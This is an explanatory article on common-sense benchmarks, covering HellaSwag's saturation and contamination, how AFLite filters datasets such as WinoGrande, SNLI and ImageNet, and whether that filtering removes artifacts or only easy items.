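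GPT-4's score left HellaSwag close to saturation. A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores, usually near the top, are too close together to tell the models apart. The leaderboard had stopped accepting submissions by November 2024, with a note that most people had always used the validation set anyway.

BERT scored lower on WikiHow than on ActivityNet, but every later model in the table scored higher on WikiHow, by between 8 and 17 points. GPT-4 scored higher than people on WikiHow but 4 points below them on ActivityNet. The long endings that made WikiHow easy for people may also have made it easy for later models, as models got better at detecting GPT's mistakes. Or the later models may have been trained on more of WikiHow.

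### Clues in the endings

HellaSwag's wrong endings have the same kind of weakness as SWAG's, though to a lesser degree. When Tamborrino and colleagues applied their method to HellaSwag, RoBERTa chose correctly 50.8 percent of the time from the endings alone, again with no fine-tuning. Adding the context raised this only to 58.8 percent. Because of this bias, they left both SWAG and HellaSwag out of the rest of their study, which compared training methods on tasks that required a model to connect the context and the answer.

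RoBERTa was newer than GPT and BERT, the two models used to build the dataset. Adversarial filtering had selected GPT endings that BERT could not tell from human writing, but a better model might still be able to tell them apart.

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, ran a similar test on ten more recent models. Eight had between one and two billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), and two had 32 billion. On average, 68 percent of a model's answers stayed the same when the context was removed. All ten models answered about 18 percent of the questions correctly without the context.

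The 68 percent includes questions that a model got wrong both times, so accuracy is easier to interpret. When the researchers scored the endings by probability, OLMo 2 32B, the more accurate of the two large models, got 87 percent with the context and about 65 percent without it. Llama 3.2 1B got 62 percent with the context and about 47 percent without it. The context therefore added roughly 22 points for the large model and 15 for the small one, and both remained far above chance without it.

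When the context is missing, a model can use other clues to choose an ending. Many of the wrong endings are absurd on their own, so a model can reject them using some knowledge of the world. Length is also a clue, but using it requires no such knowledge. Llama 3.2 1B was right 72 percent of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59 percent otherwise. Chizhov and colleagues object even to the absurd endings, arguing that a wrong answer should be wrong because of the context. By that standard, much of what HellaSwag measures isn't the skill its makers intended to test, even when the model is using knowledge of the world.

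### Reading the answers in advance

The correct WikiHow endings come from public web pages. A model whose pre-training text includes those pages has seen the correct endings, even if the benchmark itself was not in its training data. The machine-written endings do not appear on those pages, so a model that has memorized a page has an advantage in picking the correct ending from the four options.

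*Gemini* (2023) describes an experiment that showed how much this could matter. Google's developers gave their Gemini models a hundred additional training steps on web extracts that corresponded to HellaSwag's training set. Gemini Ultra then scored 96.0 percent on the validation set, and the smaller Gemini Pro scored 89.6. Their official scores, which the developers took steps to keep free of leaked data, were 87.8 and 84.7. The gains aren't exact, because the first scores came from prompts with one solved example and the official scores from prompts with ten. Still, a very small amount of training on the right websites moved Ultra from well below GPT-4's reported score to slightly above it.

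Other developers looked for overlaps between the benchmark and their training text:

- *Llama 2* (2023) reports that, of the datasets checked, only HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU appeared to have gained from contamination, and that the 70-billion-parameter model gained more than the 7-billion one.
- *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found overlaps for 12.4 percent of HellaSwag, compared with 1.1 percent of WinoGrande, a benchmark that people wrote from scratch. It suggests WikiHow's popularity as a reason.
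- *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) found substantial contamination of HellaSwag in both of the training collections it examined. On nearly all benchmarks, larger Llama models were better at exploiting such overlaps.
- *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) classes 85 percent of HellaSwag as contaminated and estimates a gain of 14.3 to 14.8 points, depending on the model.

The proportions range from 12 to 85 percent largely because there is no standard definition of a match. The Llama 3 figure counts short overlaps and uses the setting that gave the highest estimated gain, so it is probably best read as an upper estimate. These methods also compare questions that overlap with the training text to questions that don't, so the estimated effect of contamination will be too high if the overlapping questions are easier for some other reason, such as coming from WikiHow.

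*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of openly documented French and English models, provides a more direct check. The developers noticed that their models did worse on HellaSwag than similar ones, and that most of the shortfall was in the WikiHow questions. They searched OLMo 2's public training data for the last sentence of each WikiHow context followed by the correct ending, and found exact matches for 19 percent of the questions.

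OLMo 2's one-billion-parameter model scored 76.7 percent on the matched questions and 72.4 percent on WikiHow questions overall. Most of the other models, including the Gaperon models, also scored 1 to 3 points higher on the matched questions. So some of OLMo's 4.3-point gap is probably due to easier questions, or to pages that the other models were trained on too. Exact copies seem to explain only a little of its score. Paraphrases and other articles on the same topic could explain more, but a search for exact matches would miss them.

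The same developers also deliberately trained some models on benchmark test sets. Their 24-billion-parameter model rose from 75.6 to 88.3 percent on HellaSwag, while the 8-billion one rose only from 72.7 to 74.5. The proportion of test data varied between runs, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. Neither model reached GPT-4's 95.3 percent, even though both had trained on the answers, mixed in with a great deal of other text.

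Leaked text is hard to separate from clues in the endings, because both help a model that has no context. A model will give an ending it has memorized a high probability wherever it appears. Chizhov and colleagues argue that contamination isn't the main cause of their results, since models also repeated their wrong answers when the context was removed. They also found no relation between a model's consistency and how closely a question resembled one in HellaSwag's training set. This makes it unlikely that models were simply reciting the benchmark, but it is weaker evidence against leakage from WikiHow, as a question can be unlike every question in that set and still come from an article the model was trained on. The researchers say they can't rule out contamination in models whose training data is secret.

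The ActivityNet questions are probably the better evidence of real improvement. Training on WikiHow articles can't explain the rise on these questions from BERT's 51.7 percent to GPT-4's 90.1, although a model could have been trained on the captions from another source, and the endings written by GPT contain their own clues that they are wrong. *Gaperon*'s comparison also supports real improvement, since the models it tested ranked in nearly the same order on ActivityNet as on WikiHow, with smaller gaps between them. The later models are therefore very likely better at continuing a description of an everyday event, but the published results can't show how many of the 48 points between BERT and GPT-4 come from that ability.

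### What HellaSwag is used for now

Developers still report HellaSwag, mostly for smaller models and for models that have only been pre-trained. Chizhov and colleagues name Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 as recent examples. Smaller models are still far from saturating the benchmark. *Gaperon* compares models with one to two billion parameters, tested without solved examples, and their scores range from 52 percent for the Gaperon models to 73 percent for Google's Gemma 2. Models with seven to nine billion parameters, given five solved examples, score between 72 and 82 percent.

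Some researchers use HellaSwag to check that a training run has worked. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes training a copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with newly written software. The copy scored 30.5 percent on HellaSwag, compared with 29.9 percent for an established program called llm.c. Both scores are only slightly above chance, and with 10,042 questions, the random error on each is about half a point. The comparison supports the paper's conclusion that the new software works about as well as llm.c, but can't show that either is better.

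*Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) uses HellaSwag, among other benchmarks, to compare settings of a new training method on models with 270 million parameters. This comparison needs a score that tends to rise as a model gets better at predicting text, even if the score doesn't measure common sense. HellaSwag provides one with little compute. Chizhov and colleagues criticize the benchmark but accept that it can still give a useful signal of this kind alongside other tests.

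HellaSwag works best for comparing models trained on the same text, since any leaked articles then help all of them. When developers use different training data, a gap of several points may mean only that one of them included more of WikiHow.

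## How does AFLite filter without retraining a large model, and what did it do to WinoGrande?

Language models wrote every wrong ending in HellaSwag, and later models got better at recognizing such text. Filtering HellaSwag also required fine-tuning BERT-Large afresh in every round. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*, introduced AFLite, a lightweight form of adversarial filtering that avoids both problems. It starts with questions written by people, fine-tunes a large model once, and deletes the questions that simple classifiers can then answer. The researchers used it to build WinoGrande, a test of common sense modelled on the older Winograd Schema Challenge.

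### The trophy and the suitcase

A Winograd schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large." "It" means the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. People work this out easily because they know how objects fit into containers. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such pairs, called twins, as a test of whether machines have common sense.

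Twins make many shortcuts useless. A program that ignores the changed word, for example by always picking the noun mentioned first, gets one twin right and the other wrong. But the changed word can still reveal the answer by association. A sentence about a race car passing a school bus because it was going so "fast" breaks Levesque's rules, since "fast" often appears near "race car".

Good schemas are hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, managed about three an hour, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). The version that researchers usually report results on has only 273 sentences. By 2019, language models were scoring around 90 percent on a variant of it, and Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted to know whether the models had common sense or had found clues that the experts missed. Trichelair and colleagues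 had already found 37 sentences solvable by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees.

### Collecting the questions

Amazon Mechanical Turk workers wrote WinoGrande's twin sentences. Each writer had to use a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article, which made the topics more varied. The sentences had to be 15 to 30 words long, and twins had to share at least 70 percent of their words. Some pairs describe two people of the same gender with contrasting traits or roles, and others describe two objects. A blank replaces the pronoun, and the model fills it with one of two options, so chance accuracy is 50 percent.

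The writers produced 77,000 questions, or about 38,000 pairs. Three other workers then checked each question. A question passed if most of them chose the intended answer, they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and the answer couldn't be guessed just from the words near the blank. About 68 percent passed, which left 53,000.

A worker checking one question can't tell that thousands of others follow the same formula. AFLite looks for patterns of that kind.

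### How AFLite works

The researchers first fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the 53,000 questions, using 5,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. They then discarded all 6,000, presumably because a model has an unfair advantage on questions it has trained on. The fine-tuned RoBERTa converted each of the other 47,000 questions into an embedding just once, and the rest of the procedure uses these stored embeddings.

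Each round of filtering then goes as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 items at random from the pool.
2. Train a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier that outputs a probability, to predict from an item's embedding whether option 1 or option 2 is correct.
3. Have the classifier predict the answer to every item outside its training sample, and record the predictions.
4. Repeat these steps with new random samples until there are 64 classifiers.
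5. Give each item a predictability score:

   score = correct held-out predictions / all held-out predictions

6. Delete the items with the highest scores, up to a limit of 500, as long as they score at least 0.75.

The next round starts with the smaller pool. AFLite stops after a round with fewer than 500 items to delete, or once the pool has 10,000 items or fewer.

In the first round, each of the 64 classifiers trains on 10,000 of the 47,000 items and makes predictions for the other 37,000. Each item therefore gets, on average, 64 × 37,000 / 47,000, or about 50, held-out predictions. If 45 of 50 are correct, the item's score is 0.90 and AFLite can delete it.

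It might still stay in the dataset after this round if at least 500 other items score higher. Its score may fall in the next round, because the classifiers can no longer learn from the deleted items, some of which may have shared its pattern. This is a good reason to delete in small batches. When thousands of items share a clue, removing some of them can weaken the clue enough for the rest to stay.

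The scores also become less reliable as the pool shrinks. Near the end, with about 12,300 items left, each classifier trains on most of the pool, so an item gets only about 12 held-out predictions and needs nine correct to reach 0.75. Random guessing would achieve that about 7 percent of the time, compared with well under 0.1 percent in the first round. This calculation treats the 64 classifiers as independent, but their training samples overlap heavily by then. Still, some of the last items were probably deleted by chance.

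### Deleting questions instead of changing them

AFLite needs only labelled items and their embeddings, not the generator that AF uses to supply replacement answers. It can therefore filter datasets whose answers can't be swapped for generated ones, such as WinoGrande, where both options have to be things that the sentence mentions.

AFLite also takes much less computation than AF. It removes at most 500 items per round, so cutting 47,000 items to the final 12,282 takes about 70 rounds and 4,500 logistic regressions. Each regression is tiny compared with fine-tuning RoBERTa, which AF would have had to do in every round.

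The drawback is that AFLite deleted about three quarters of the questions it scored, all of which people had written and checked. Bowman and Dahl's objection applies more directly here than it does to AF, because deleting a question also removes a test of whatever skill it required.

### What the filter removed

To measure the effect, Sakaguchi and colleagues reduced every embedding to a single number, its position along the direction in which the embeddings vary most. They then compared two distributions of these numbers, p for items whose answer is option 1 and q for items whose answer is option 2, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

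KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. It was 2.53 before filtering and 0.12 after AFLite.

Deleting items at random barely changed the divergence, which stayed at 2.51, so the smaller size of the dataset doesn't explain the drop under AFLite. A filter based on word association lowered the divergence only to 2.42. It measured how strongly each word is associated with option 1 being correct, added up these values for each sentence, and kept only twins with similar totals.

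The drop to 0.12 confirms that AFLite did what it was designed to do, but the test is lenient because it uses the same embeddings as the filter. The drop also doesn't show that the classifiers had been using artifacts. RoBERTa had trained on 5,000 questions before it produced the embeddings, so they probably already contained much of its prediction for each answer, whether that came from a shortcut or from common sense.

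The deleted questions help show what the classifiers had found. In one pair, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. In another, William climbs only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is very weak or very strong. In both pairs, a model can answer by matching the positive word with the option described positively and the negative word with the other. A filter that counts single words can miss this, because "exciting" doesn't favor option 1 or option 2 in general.

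In one pair that AFLite kept, Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" has less time to get ready for school in one sentence and more in the other. Neither wake-up time is good or bad in itself, so matching sentiments doesn't help identify who "he" is.

The sentiment pattern is a convincing example of a shortcut, but it overlaps with common sense, like the clue about dogs and animals in SNLI. People tend to play with things they find exciting, and a model could use that knowledge to answer the monkey question.

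### How models did in 2019

The 12,282 remaining questions form a training set of 9,248, a development set of 1,267 and a test set of 1,767. The researchers also released 31,690 of the deleted questions as extra training data, bringing the full training set to 40,938.

After training on the full training set, RoBERTa scored 79.1 percent on the test set and BERT scored 64.9 percent. A majority vote of three workers scored 94.0 percent. When trained on only the blank, the two words before it and everything after it, RoBERTa scored 50.0 percent and BERT scored 51.9 percent, so the words around the blank were almost useless on their own.

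The same kind of RoBERTa model, trained on WinoGrande, scored 90.1 percent on the original 273 sentences. Sakaguchi and colleagues saw this partly as a warning that older tests contain artifacts that make models look better than they are.

### Why did the filtered training set teach nothing?

According to a footnote in the paper, RoBERTa and BERT both stayed at chance when trained on only the 9,248 questions that survived filtering. The table compares this with RoBERTa's test accuracy after training on samples of different sizes from the full training set, 77 percent of which consists of questions AFLite deleted.

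| Training questions | Kind | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | full set | 50.4% |
| 640 | full set | 58.6% |
| 2,558 | full set | 67.6% |
| 9,248 | filtered only | about 50% |
| 10,234 | full set | 74.7% |
| 40,938 | full set | 79.1% |

The size of the training set can't explain the difference. RoBERTa learned more from 640 mixed questions than from 9,248 filtered ones.

Adding the deleted questions to the training data took RoBERTa from chance to 79.1 percent on a test made up entirely of questions that had survived the filter. If the deleted questions had taught it only artifacts, they shouldn't have helped much on that test. The simplest explanation is that many of them were clear examples of the task that could teach a model something that also works on harder questions. AFLite deletes such examples along with the ones that contain shortcuts.

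Another possibility is that the test questions still contain patterns that a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa can use but a linear classifier can't, and that the deleted questions taught RoBERTa to use them. Training may also have failed, as it sometimes did with BERT during the filtering of HellaSwag. The footnote doesn't describe the runs, but training is less likely to have failed for two models than for one.

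The filtered set seems to meet the SWAG paper's definition of an adversarial dataset almost perfectly, but so would a set with random labels. The human score of 94 percent rules out random labels here, but it doesn't show that the set is suitable for training.

The footnote also affects how to interpret RoBERTa's 79.1 percent accuracy. WinoGrande's main results, unlike HellaSwag's, come from training on mostly unfiltered questions and testing on fully filtered ones. This mismatch could explain part of RoBERTa's gap to human accuracy.

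### Broken twins and flawed questions

AFLite scores each question separately, so it can delete one twin and keep the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the filtered questions had no twin. Kocijan and colleagues recounted and found 56 percent. Neither paper explains the difference, but the second figure is probably better because it was an explicit correction of the first.

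A question without its twin is less protected against clues outside the changed word, such as the order of the nouns. Such a clue always gives the wrong answer to one question in a complete pair, but it can give the right answer to every unpaired question. The development set's answers are evenly split between options 1 and 2, which rules out only the simplest of these clues.

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed giving a model credit only when it answers both sentences in a twin pair correctly. Their RoBERTa model, trained on WinoGrande, scored 71.5 percent on the development set by the usual method and 58.5 percent when scored by pairs. Random guessing would score 25 percent by pairs.

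They also looked for artifacts by removing parts of the sentences. With both candidate nouns deleted, RoBERTa scored 53.1 percent on WinoGrande and 60.7 percent on the original schemas. With only the part of the sentence containing the pronoun, it scored 53.1 and 64.9 percent. By these tests, WinoGrande, which crowd workers wrote and AFLite filtered, had fewer artifacts than the original schemas, which experts wrote. The difference isn't due to AFLite alone, because workers had already rejected questions that could be answered from the words near the blank.

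Kocijan and colleagues are much more critical. They argue that many of the filtered questions aren't real Winograd schemas, and give these examples:

- Justin has a diagnosis of bipolar disorder and Robert one of anxiety, and the question is who had terrible nerves. The association between "anxiety" and "nerves" is enough to answer it.
- A waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the blank "were square". The sentence has already stated the answer.
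- George prefers a knife to a gun in a duel because one of them could "partially injure" the duellists, which is hard to make sense of at all.

The question about nerves shows a limit of the method. AFLite deletes an item when classifiers trained on other items can predict its answer, so it is good at finding patterns that many questions share but can miss a giveaway that occurs in only one. The workers' checks should have caught the giveaway in the nerves question but didn't.

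### Do models depend on the wording?

In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) rewrote WinoGrande's development questions so that the blank comes at the end, leaving out 82 questions they considered flawed. All ten models in their main test did worse on the new versions, by 6 to 12 points. Llama 2 70B fell from 78 to 70 percent. They conclude that WinoGrande overestimates the models' reasoning, and that AFLite's filtering may no longer work against large language models.

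But the rewriting also changed how they scored the models. For the original sentences, they put each option in the blank and compared the probabilities of the words that followed. For the new ones, they compared the probabilities of the options themselves. They acknowledge that this could explain the drop. Some rewritten sentences may also be worse than the originals, since three annotators unanimously accepted only 85 percent of a sample. The result shows that scores depend on the wording and the scoring method, but it doesn't show that the models were using artifacts that AFLite had missed.

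Memorization doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Gevers and colleagues found 22 of the 1,267 development questions in a copy of the training text used for the first LLaMA models, but those models didn't do significantly better on those questions. Most models' accuracy fell when the researchers rewrote 100 test questions, even though the answers to the original questions had never been published.

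### Scores since 2019

Sakaguchi and colleagues extrapolated RoBERTa's learning curve and estimated that models of the time would need more than 118,000 training questions to match people. As with HellaSwag's forecast, a better model made the estimate irrelevant. By 2021, UNICORN had scored 91.2 percent. It used T5, a larger language model from Google, and was trained on WinoGrande together with other commonsense datasets. Kocijan and colleagues remark that WinoGrande delayed human-level scores only briefly, and that there was little progress in common sense in that time.

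Researchers now test general-purpose models on WinoGrande without fine-tuning them on it. Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025), in *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, tested several on the original English questions, then compared the results with those on a translation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports scores for models that have only been pre-trained. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, compared two open models with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among given options and writes no text.

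| Year | Model | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RoBERTa | fine-tuned | 79.1% |
| 2021 | UNICORN | fine-tuned | 91.2% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | a few examples | 87.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-5, without reasoning | three examples | 83.5% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimal reasoning | three examples | 89.6% |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | three examples | 94.7% |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, base model | no examples | 81.5% |
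| 2026 | Gemma-4-E4B | no examples | 61.6% |
| 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | no examples | 76.3% |
| 2026 | Jev | no examples | 91.4% |
| | People | majority of three | 94.0% |

The table isn't a fair ranking, because the methods and the amount of reasoning allowed differ, and the scores of Jev, Gemma and Qwen are for the development set. But fine-tuning clearly made a large difference, since Qwen3.8-27B, a far newer and larger model than RoBERTa, scores lower without it. Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that models were learning much of the common sense they needed for WinoGrande from its large training set, and recommended using the dataset only for testing. The language models they tried without fine-tuning did no better than chance under their stricter scoring. Today's models do far better than chance under the usual scoring, so pre-training now evidently provides much of what RoBERTa had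 to learn from the 40,938 questions.

WinoGrande still separates some models that HellaSwag doesn't. Jev and Qwen score 95.5 and 94.9 percent on HellaSwag, but their WinoGrande scores are 15 points apart. Some of that gap could come from leaked questions. Jev's training data is secret, and Deußer and colleagues advise caution about its results on old English benchmarks, after finding it suspiciously good at exam questions that require calculation.

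The best models have little room left to improve on WinoGrande. While translating the test set, Ojastu and colleagues found that 89 of its 1,767 questions, or 5 percent, were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Four large open models averaged 56.5 percent on these, close to guessing, and 81.3 percent on the questions that needed no correction or cultural adaptation. A model that also scored 56.5 percent on the flawed questions but answered all the others correctly would score about 98 percent overall, only three points above Claude Sonnet 4.5.

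## Does AFLite remove artifacts, or just easy items?

AFLite removes both artifacts and items that are just easy. After filtering, simple clues to the answer became much weaker in several datasets, but some sound, easy items disappeared too. WinoGrande had left the question open because its deleted items turned out to be useful for training. Le Bras and colleagues, including three of WinoGrande's four creators, then developed a theory of what AFLite does and tried it on well-known language and image datasets.

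### What AFLite minimizes

The theory starts from a quantity called representation bias. This is the best accuracy that classifiers of a given type can reach on held-out items when they use a given set of features, usually embeddings. To make it something that can be calculated, Le Bras and colleagues define it as an average over random splits of the data:

R(Φ, S, M) = E[accuracy on T of a classifier trained on the rest of S]

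Here Φ is the set of features, S is the dataset, M is the type of classifier, and T is a random part of S that the classifier doesn't train on. E is the average over all choices of T. A dataset with a low R is adversarial for classifiers of type M that use the features Φ. This is close to the SWAG paper's definition of an adversarial dataset, but uses accuracy instead of loss.

The ideal filter, AFOPT, would choose the subset of the full dataset D with the lowest R:

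S* = argmin R(Φ, S, M), over all S ⊆ D with at least n items

Nobody can run AFOPT on a real dataset. Even 100 items have more than 10³⁰ subsets, and calculating R exactly for one large subset means averaging over too many splits to compute.

AFLite's shortcut comes from rewriting R as a sum over items. Suppose that every T has the same size and the same chance of being drawn. Let f(T, i) be 1 if the classifier trained without T predicts item i's label correctly, and 0 if it doesn't. The accuracy on T is then the average of f over the items in T. Averaging over every T and grouping the terms by item gives

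R = Σᵢ p(i), with p(i) = (1/|S|) × E[f(T, i), given that T contains i]

where |S| is the number of items. The expectation on the right is the share of held-out predictions for item i that are correct, which is the item's predictability score. R is therefore just the average predictability score, and AFLite estimates each score from 64 random splits instead of all of them.

Deleting the highest-scoring items may not be the best way to lower R, the average score. If three items have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, R is 0.7, and deleting the first item lowers it to 0.6 as long as the other scores stay the same. But those scores may change, because the classifiers now train on different data. Deleting an item with a middling score could lower R more if the classifiers were learning from it how to predict many others. AFLite recalculates the scores after each batch of deletions but doesn't estimate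 beforehand how a deletion will change them, so it can miss the best subset.

R is high whenever the features predict the label, whether or not they do so through an artifact. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that a filter with a strong enough model would therefore remove the task itself. They illustrate this with a rule called XOR, in which the label is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the label on its own, but the pair determines it. If the dataset were also balanced over pairs, each pair would appear equally often with both labels, and no model could learn the rule from it. Filtering too little leaves some artifacts in place, and they question whether any intermediate amount of filtering would remove the artifacts and keep the task.

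### An artifact planted on purpose

To find out what AFLite deletes, Le Bras and colleagues built a dataset with a known artifact. They generated points in two concentric circles and labeled each point by its circle. No straight line separates the circles, so a linear classifier can't tell them apart, but a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM) can. They then gave every point extra numbers. A linear classifier could predict the label from these numbers for 75 percent of the points, and the numbers were random for the rest.

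The experiment used four versions of the data, with the circles at different distances from each other. Before filtering, a linear classifier's accuracy was between 74 and 84 percent. After AFLite, it was between 51 and 53 percent, close to guessing. The SVM's accuracy fell much less, from 84–97 percent to 71–91 percent.

AFLite had removed most of the planted clue and left a task that a suitable model could still do. But the experiment made this easy, because a linear classifier can't separate the circles, so any success it has must come from the planted numbers.

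The same isn't true of text. As with WinoGrande, the embeddings come from a RoBERTa model already trained on part of the data, so they also reflect answers the model gets right by doing the task. A partial-input filter avoids some of this problem. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a loop like AFLite's on questions about images, but withhold the image from the classifier. They note that AFLite's classifiers usually receive the full input.

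### What happened to SNLI

For SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a tenth of the training data to produce the embeddings. AFLite then deleted up to 10,000 items per round, using the same 0.75 threshold as for WinoGrande, until about 92,000 of the 550,000 training items were left. The table gives the percent accuracy of models trained on the full, random and filtered training sets. The

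first two are tested on SNLI's development set, and the third on a filtered version of that set. The word-association model uses only how strongly each word is associated with each label.

| Model | All items | Random 92,000 | Filtered 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| BERT, hypothesis only | 71.5 | 70.1 | 48.4 |
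| Word association | 54.5 | 52.0 | 41.9 |

The hypothesis-only scores are the best evidence that AFLite removed artifacts. Without the premise, RoBERTa scored 23.5 points lower after filtering, but less than 2 points lower with a random subset of the same size. AFLite achieved this without a list of suspicious words or an instruction to look at hypotheses.

Some clues probably remain, since 48.5 percent is still well above a third. It is hard to know how many, because the filtered data contains many more neutral items than contradictions, so a model that always answered "neutral" would also score above a third.

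The full RoBERTa model lost 30 points, more than the hypothesis-only model. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that AFLite may have removed a larger class of artifacts than the partial-input test can detect. That is possible, but deleting items that RoBERTa answers by ordinary inference would have the same effect. Comparison with the random subset can't separate these explanations, because it controls only for the amount of training data.

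AFLite deleted both kinds of item. One deleted item has the premise "The dog is catching a treat" and the hypothesis "The cat is not catching a treat." It is wrongly labeled a contradiction, since the premise doesn't mention a cat. A model can predict that label only from a clue such as the word "cat". In another deleted item, the premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand, and the hypothesis is "A man smiles." This item is correctly labeled entailment and is simply easy. The researchers acknowledge that AFLite may delete genuinely easy items. Human accuracy also fell on the filtered data, though by much less than RoBERTa's.

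RoBERTa scored 62.6 percent after repeated filtering, but 72.1 percent when the researchers used one model to delete the most predictable items in a single pass, keeping the same number of items. Rescoring the remaining items evidently finds patterns that one pass misses, but a harder dataset doesn't necessarily have fewer artifacts.

In two other datasets, filtering lowered the accuracy of models that saw only part of the input, but much more on MultiNLI than on QNLI. On MultiNLI, RoBERTa fell from 90.3 to 66.2 percent, and its hypothesis-only version fell from 60.3 to 44.4. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, RoBERTa fell from 93.7 to 77.7 percent, but a version that received only the sentence fell just 4.5 points, from 63.9 to 59.4. Guessing gets about half of QNLI right because it has two labels, so most of the sentence-only advantage survived the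 filter. Most of RoBERTa's drop on QNLI therefore had a cause other than the removal of clues in the sentences. It may have been the loss of clues that involve both the question and the sentence, such as shared words, or the loss of easy items.

### Does filtered training data teach more?

If AFLite removes artifacts from training data, a model trained on the remaining items should do better on an out-of-distribution test, whose items were collected differently, so the same artifacts are less likely to help. To test this, Le Bras and colleagues kept a larger part of SNLI (182,000 items) and trained RoBERTa on it five times with different random seeds.

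The clearest gains were on HANS, which tests whether models assume a hypothesis must be true if its words all appear in the premise. In the lexical-overlap type, the words can appear in any order. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" contains every word of "The judge thanked the lawyer" but doesn't entail it. In the subsequence type, the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, as "the lawyer slept" is in "The judge near the lawyer slept." In the constituent type, it is a complete clause or phrase from the premise, such as "the judge slept" in "If the judge slept, the lawyer left."

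| Test | All 550,000 | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| Diagnostics, knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Stress test, competence | 77.9 | 68.4 | 79.1 |
| Stress test, noise | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

RoBERTa scored higher on HANS when trained on the filtered third of SNLI than when trained on the whole dataset, and much lower when trained on a random third. This is good evidence that the items AFLite keeps are more informative than average. It is weaker evidence that RoBERTa had stopped relying on overlap. The HANS scores cover only items whose hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise. A model trained on data with a large share of neutral items may answer "entailment" less often, which would raise these scores without any better understanding.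 The constituent result also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

Scores on the other tests changed little. In the Diagnostics set, which experts wrote to cover particular kinds of reasoning, the filtered data gave slightly better results than the full data on logic and word meaning, but worse results on items about who did what to whom (69.9 percent against 72.6). The random subset did best on items that need knowledge of the world. On the stress tests, which add difficulties such as irrelevant text and typing errors, results from the full and filtered data differed by less than 2 points.

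Adversarial NLI is a harder inference dataset for which people wrote hypotheses to fool a model. A RoBERTa model trained on filtered SNLI and then on Adversarial NLI scored 65.1 percent on the dataset's first round, compared with 58.5 percent for a model that started with all of SNLI. The gains on the next two rounds were 0.8 and 2.7 points. These are single runs without a random-subset control, so the small gains may be due to chance.

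RoBERTa clearly learned something from filtered SNLI, whereas it had learned nothing from the filtered part of WinoGrande. One likely reason is that SNLI's 182,000 remaining items, which were filtered less strictly, still include many clear examples of the task, while WinoGrande's 9,248 may not.

### ImageNet

Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to select 40 percent of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that models sort into categories. AFLite used features from EfficientNet-B7, then one of the best image classifiers. After filtering, EfficientNet-B7's accuracy fell from 84.4 percent to 63.5 percent. With a random 40 percent of the training images, it scored 78.8 percent, so the smaller training set accounts for about a quarter of the drop.

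The deleted images resembled one another more than the kept ones did. For the monarch butterfly, AFLite kept a picture of a cocoon, and for the chickadee, a small bird, it kept unusual poses. The researchers call the preference for standard poses one of ImageNet's biases. Testing on unusual poses would reveal a weakness in a classifier that recognizes only standard ones. But recognizing a typical picture of a butterfly is also part of the task, and the animal's usual appearance isn't an artifact in the way that "nobody" is in SNLI.

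EfficientNet-B7 did better when trained on all of ImageNet than on the 40 percent of images that AFLite kept. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers tend to get them wrong, it scored 20.6 percent after training on the full dataset, 10.4 percent after training on the filtered images, and 8.5 percent after training on a random set of the same size. Filtering with AFLite was slightly better than choosing images at random, but keeping all the images helped the model far more.

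### Which clues count as artifacts?

People disagree about AFLite partly because they define "artifact" differently. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a strict definition for tests of language understanding, under which no single word should predict the label. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows it can also be sarcastic. A model that relies on the word has learned how people tend to write reviews rather than how to work out what a review means. By this standard, the clue in the item about dogs and animals is also an artifact, even though it reflects a real fact.

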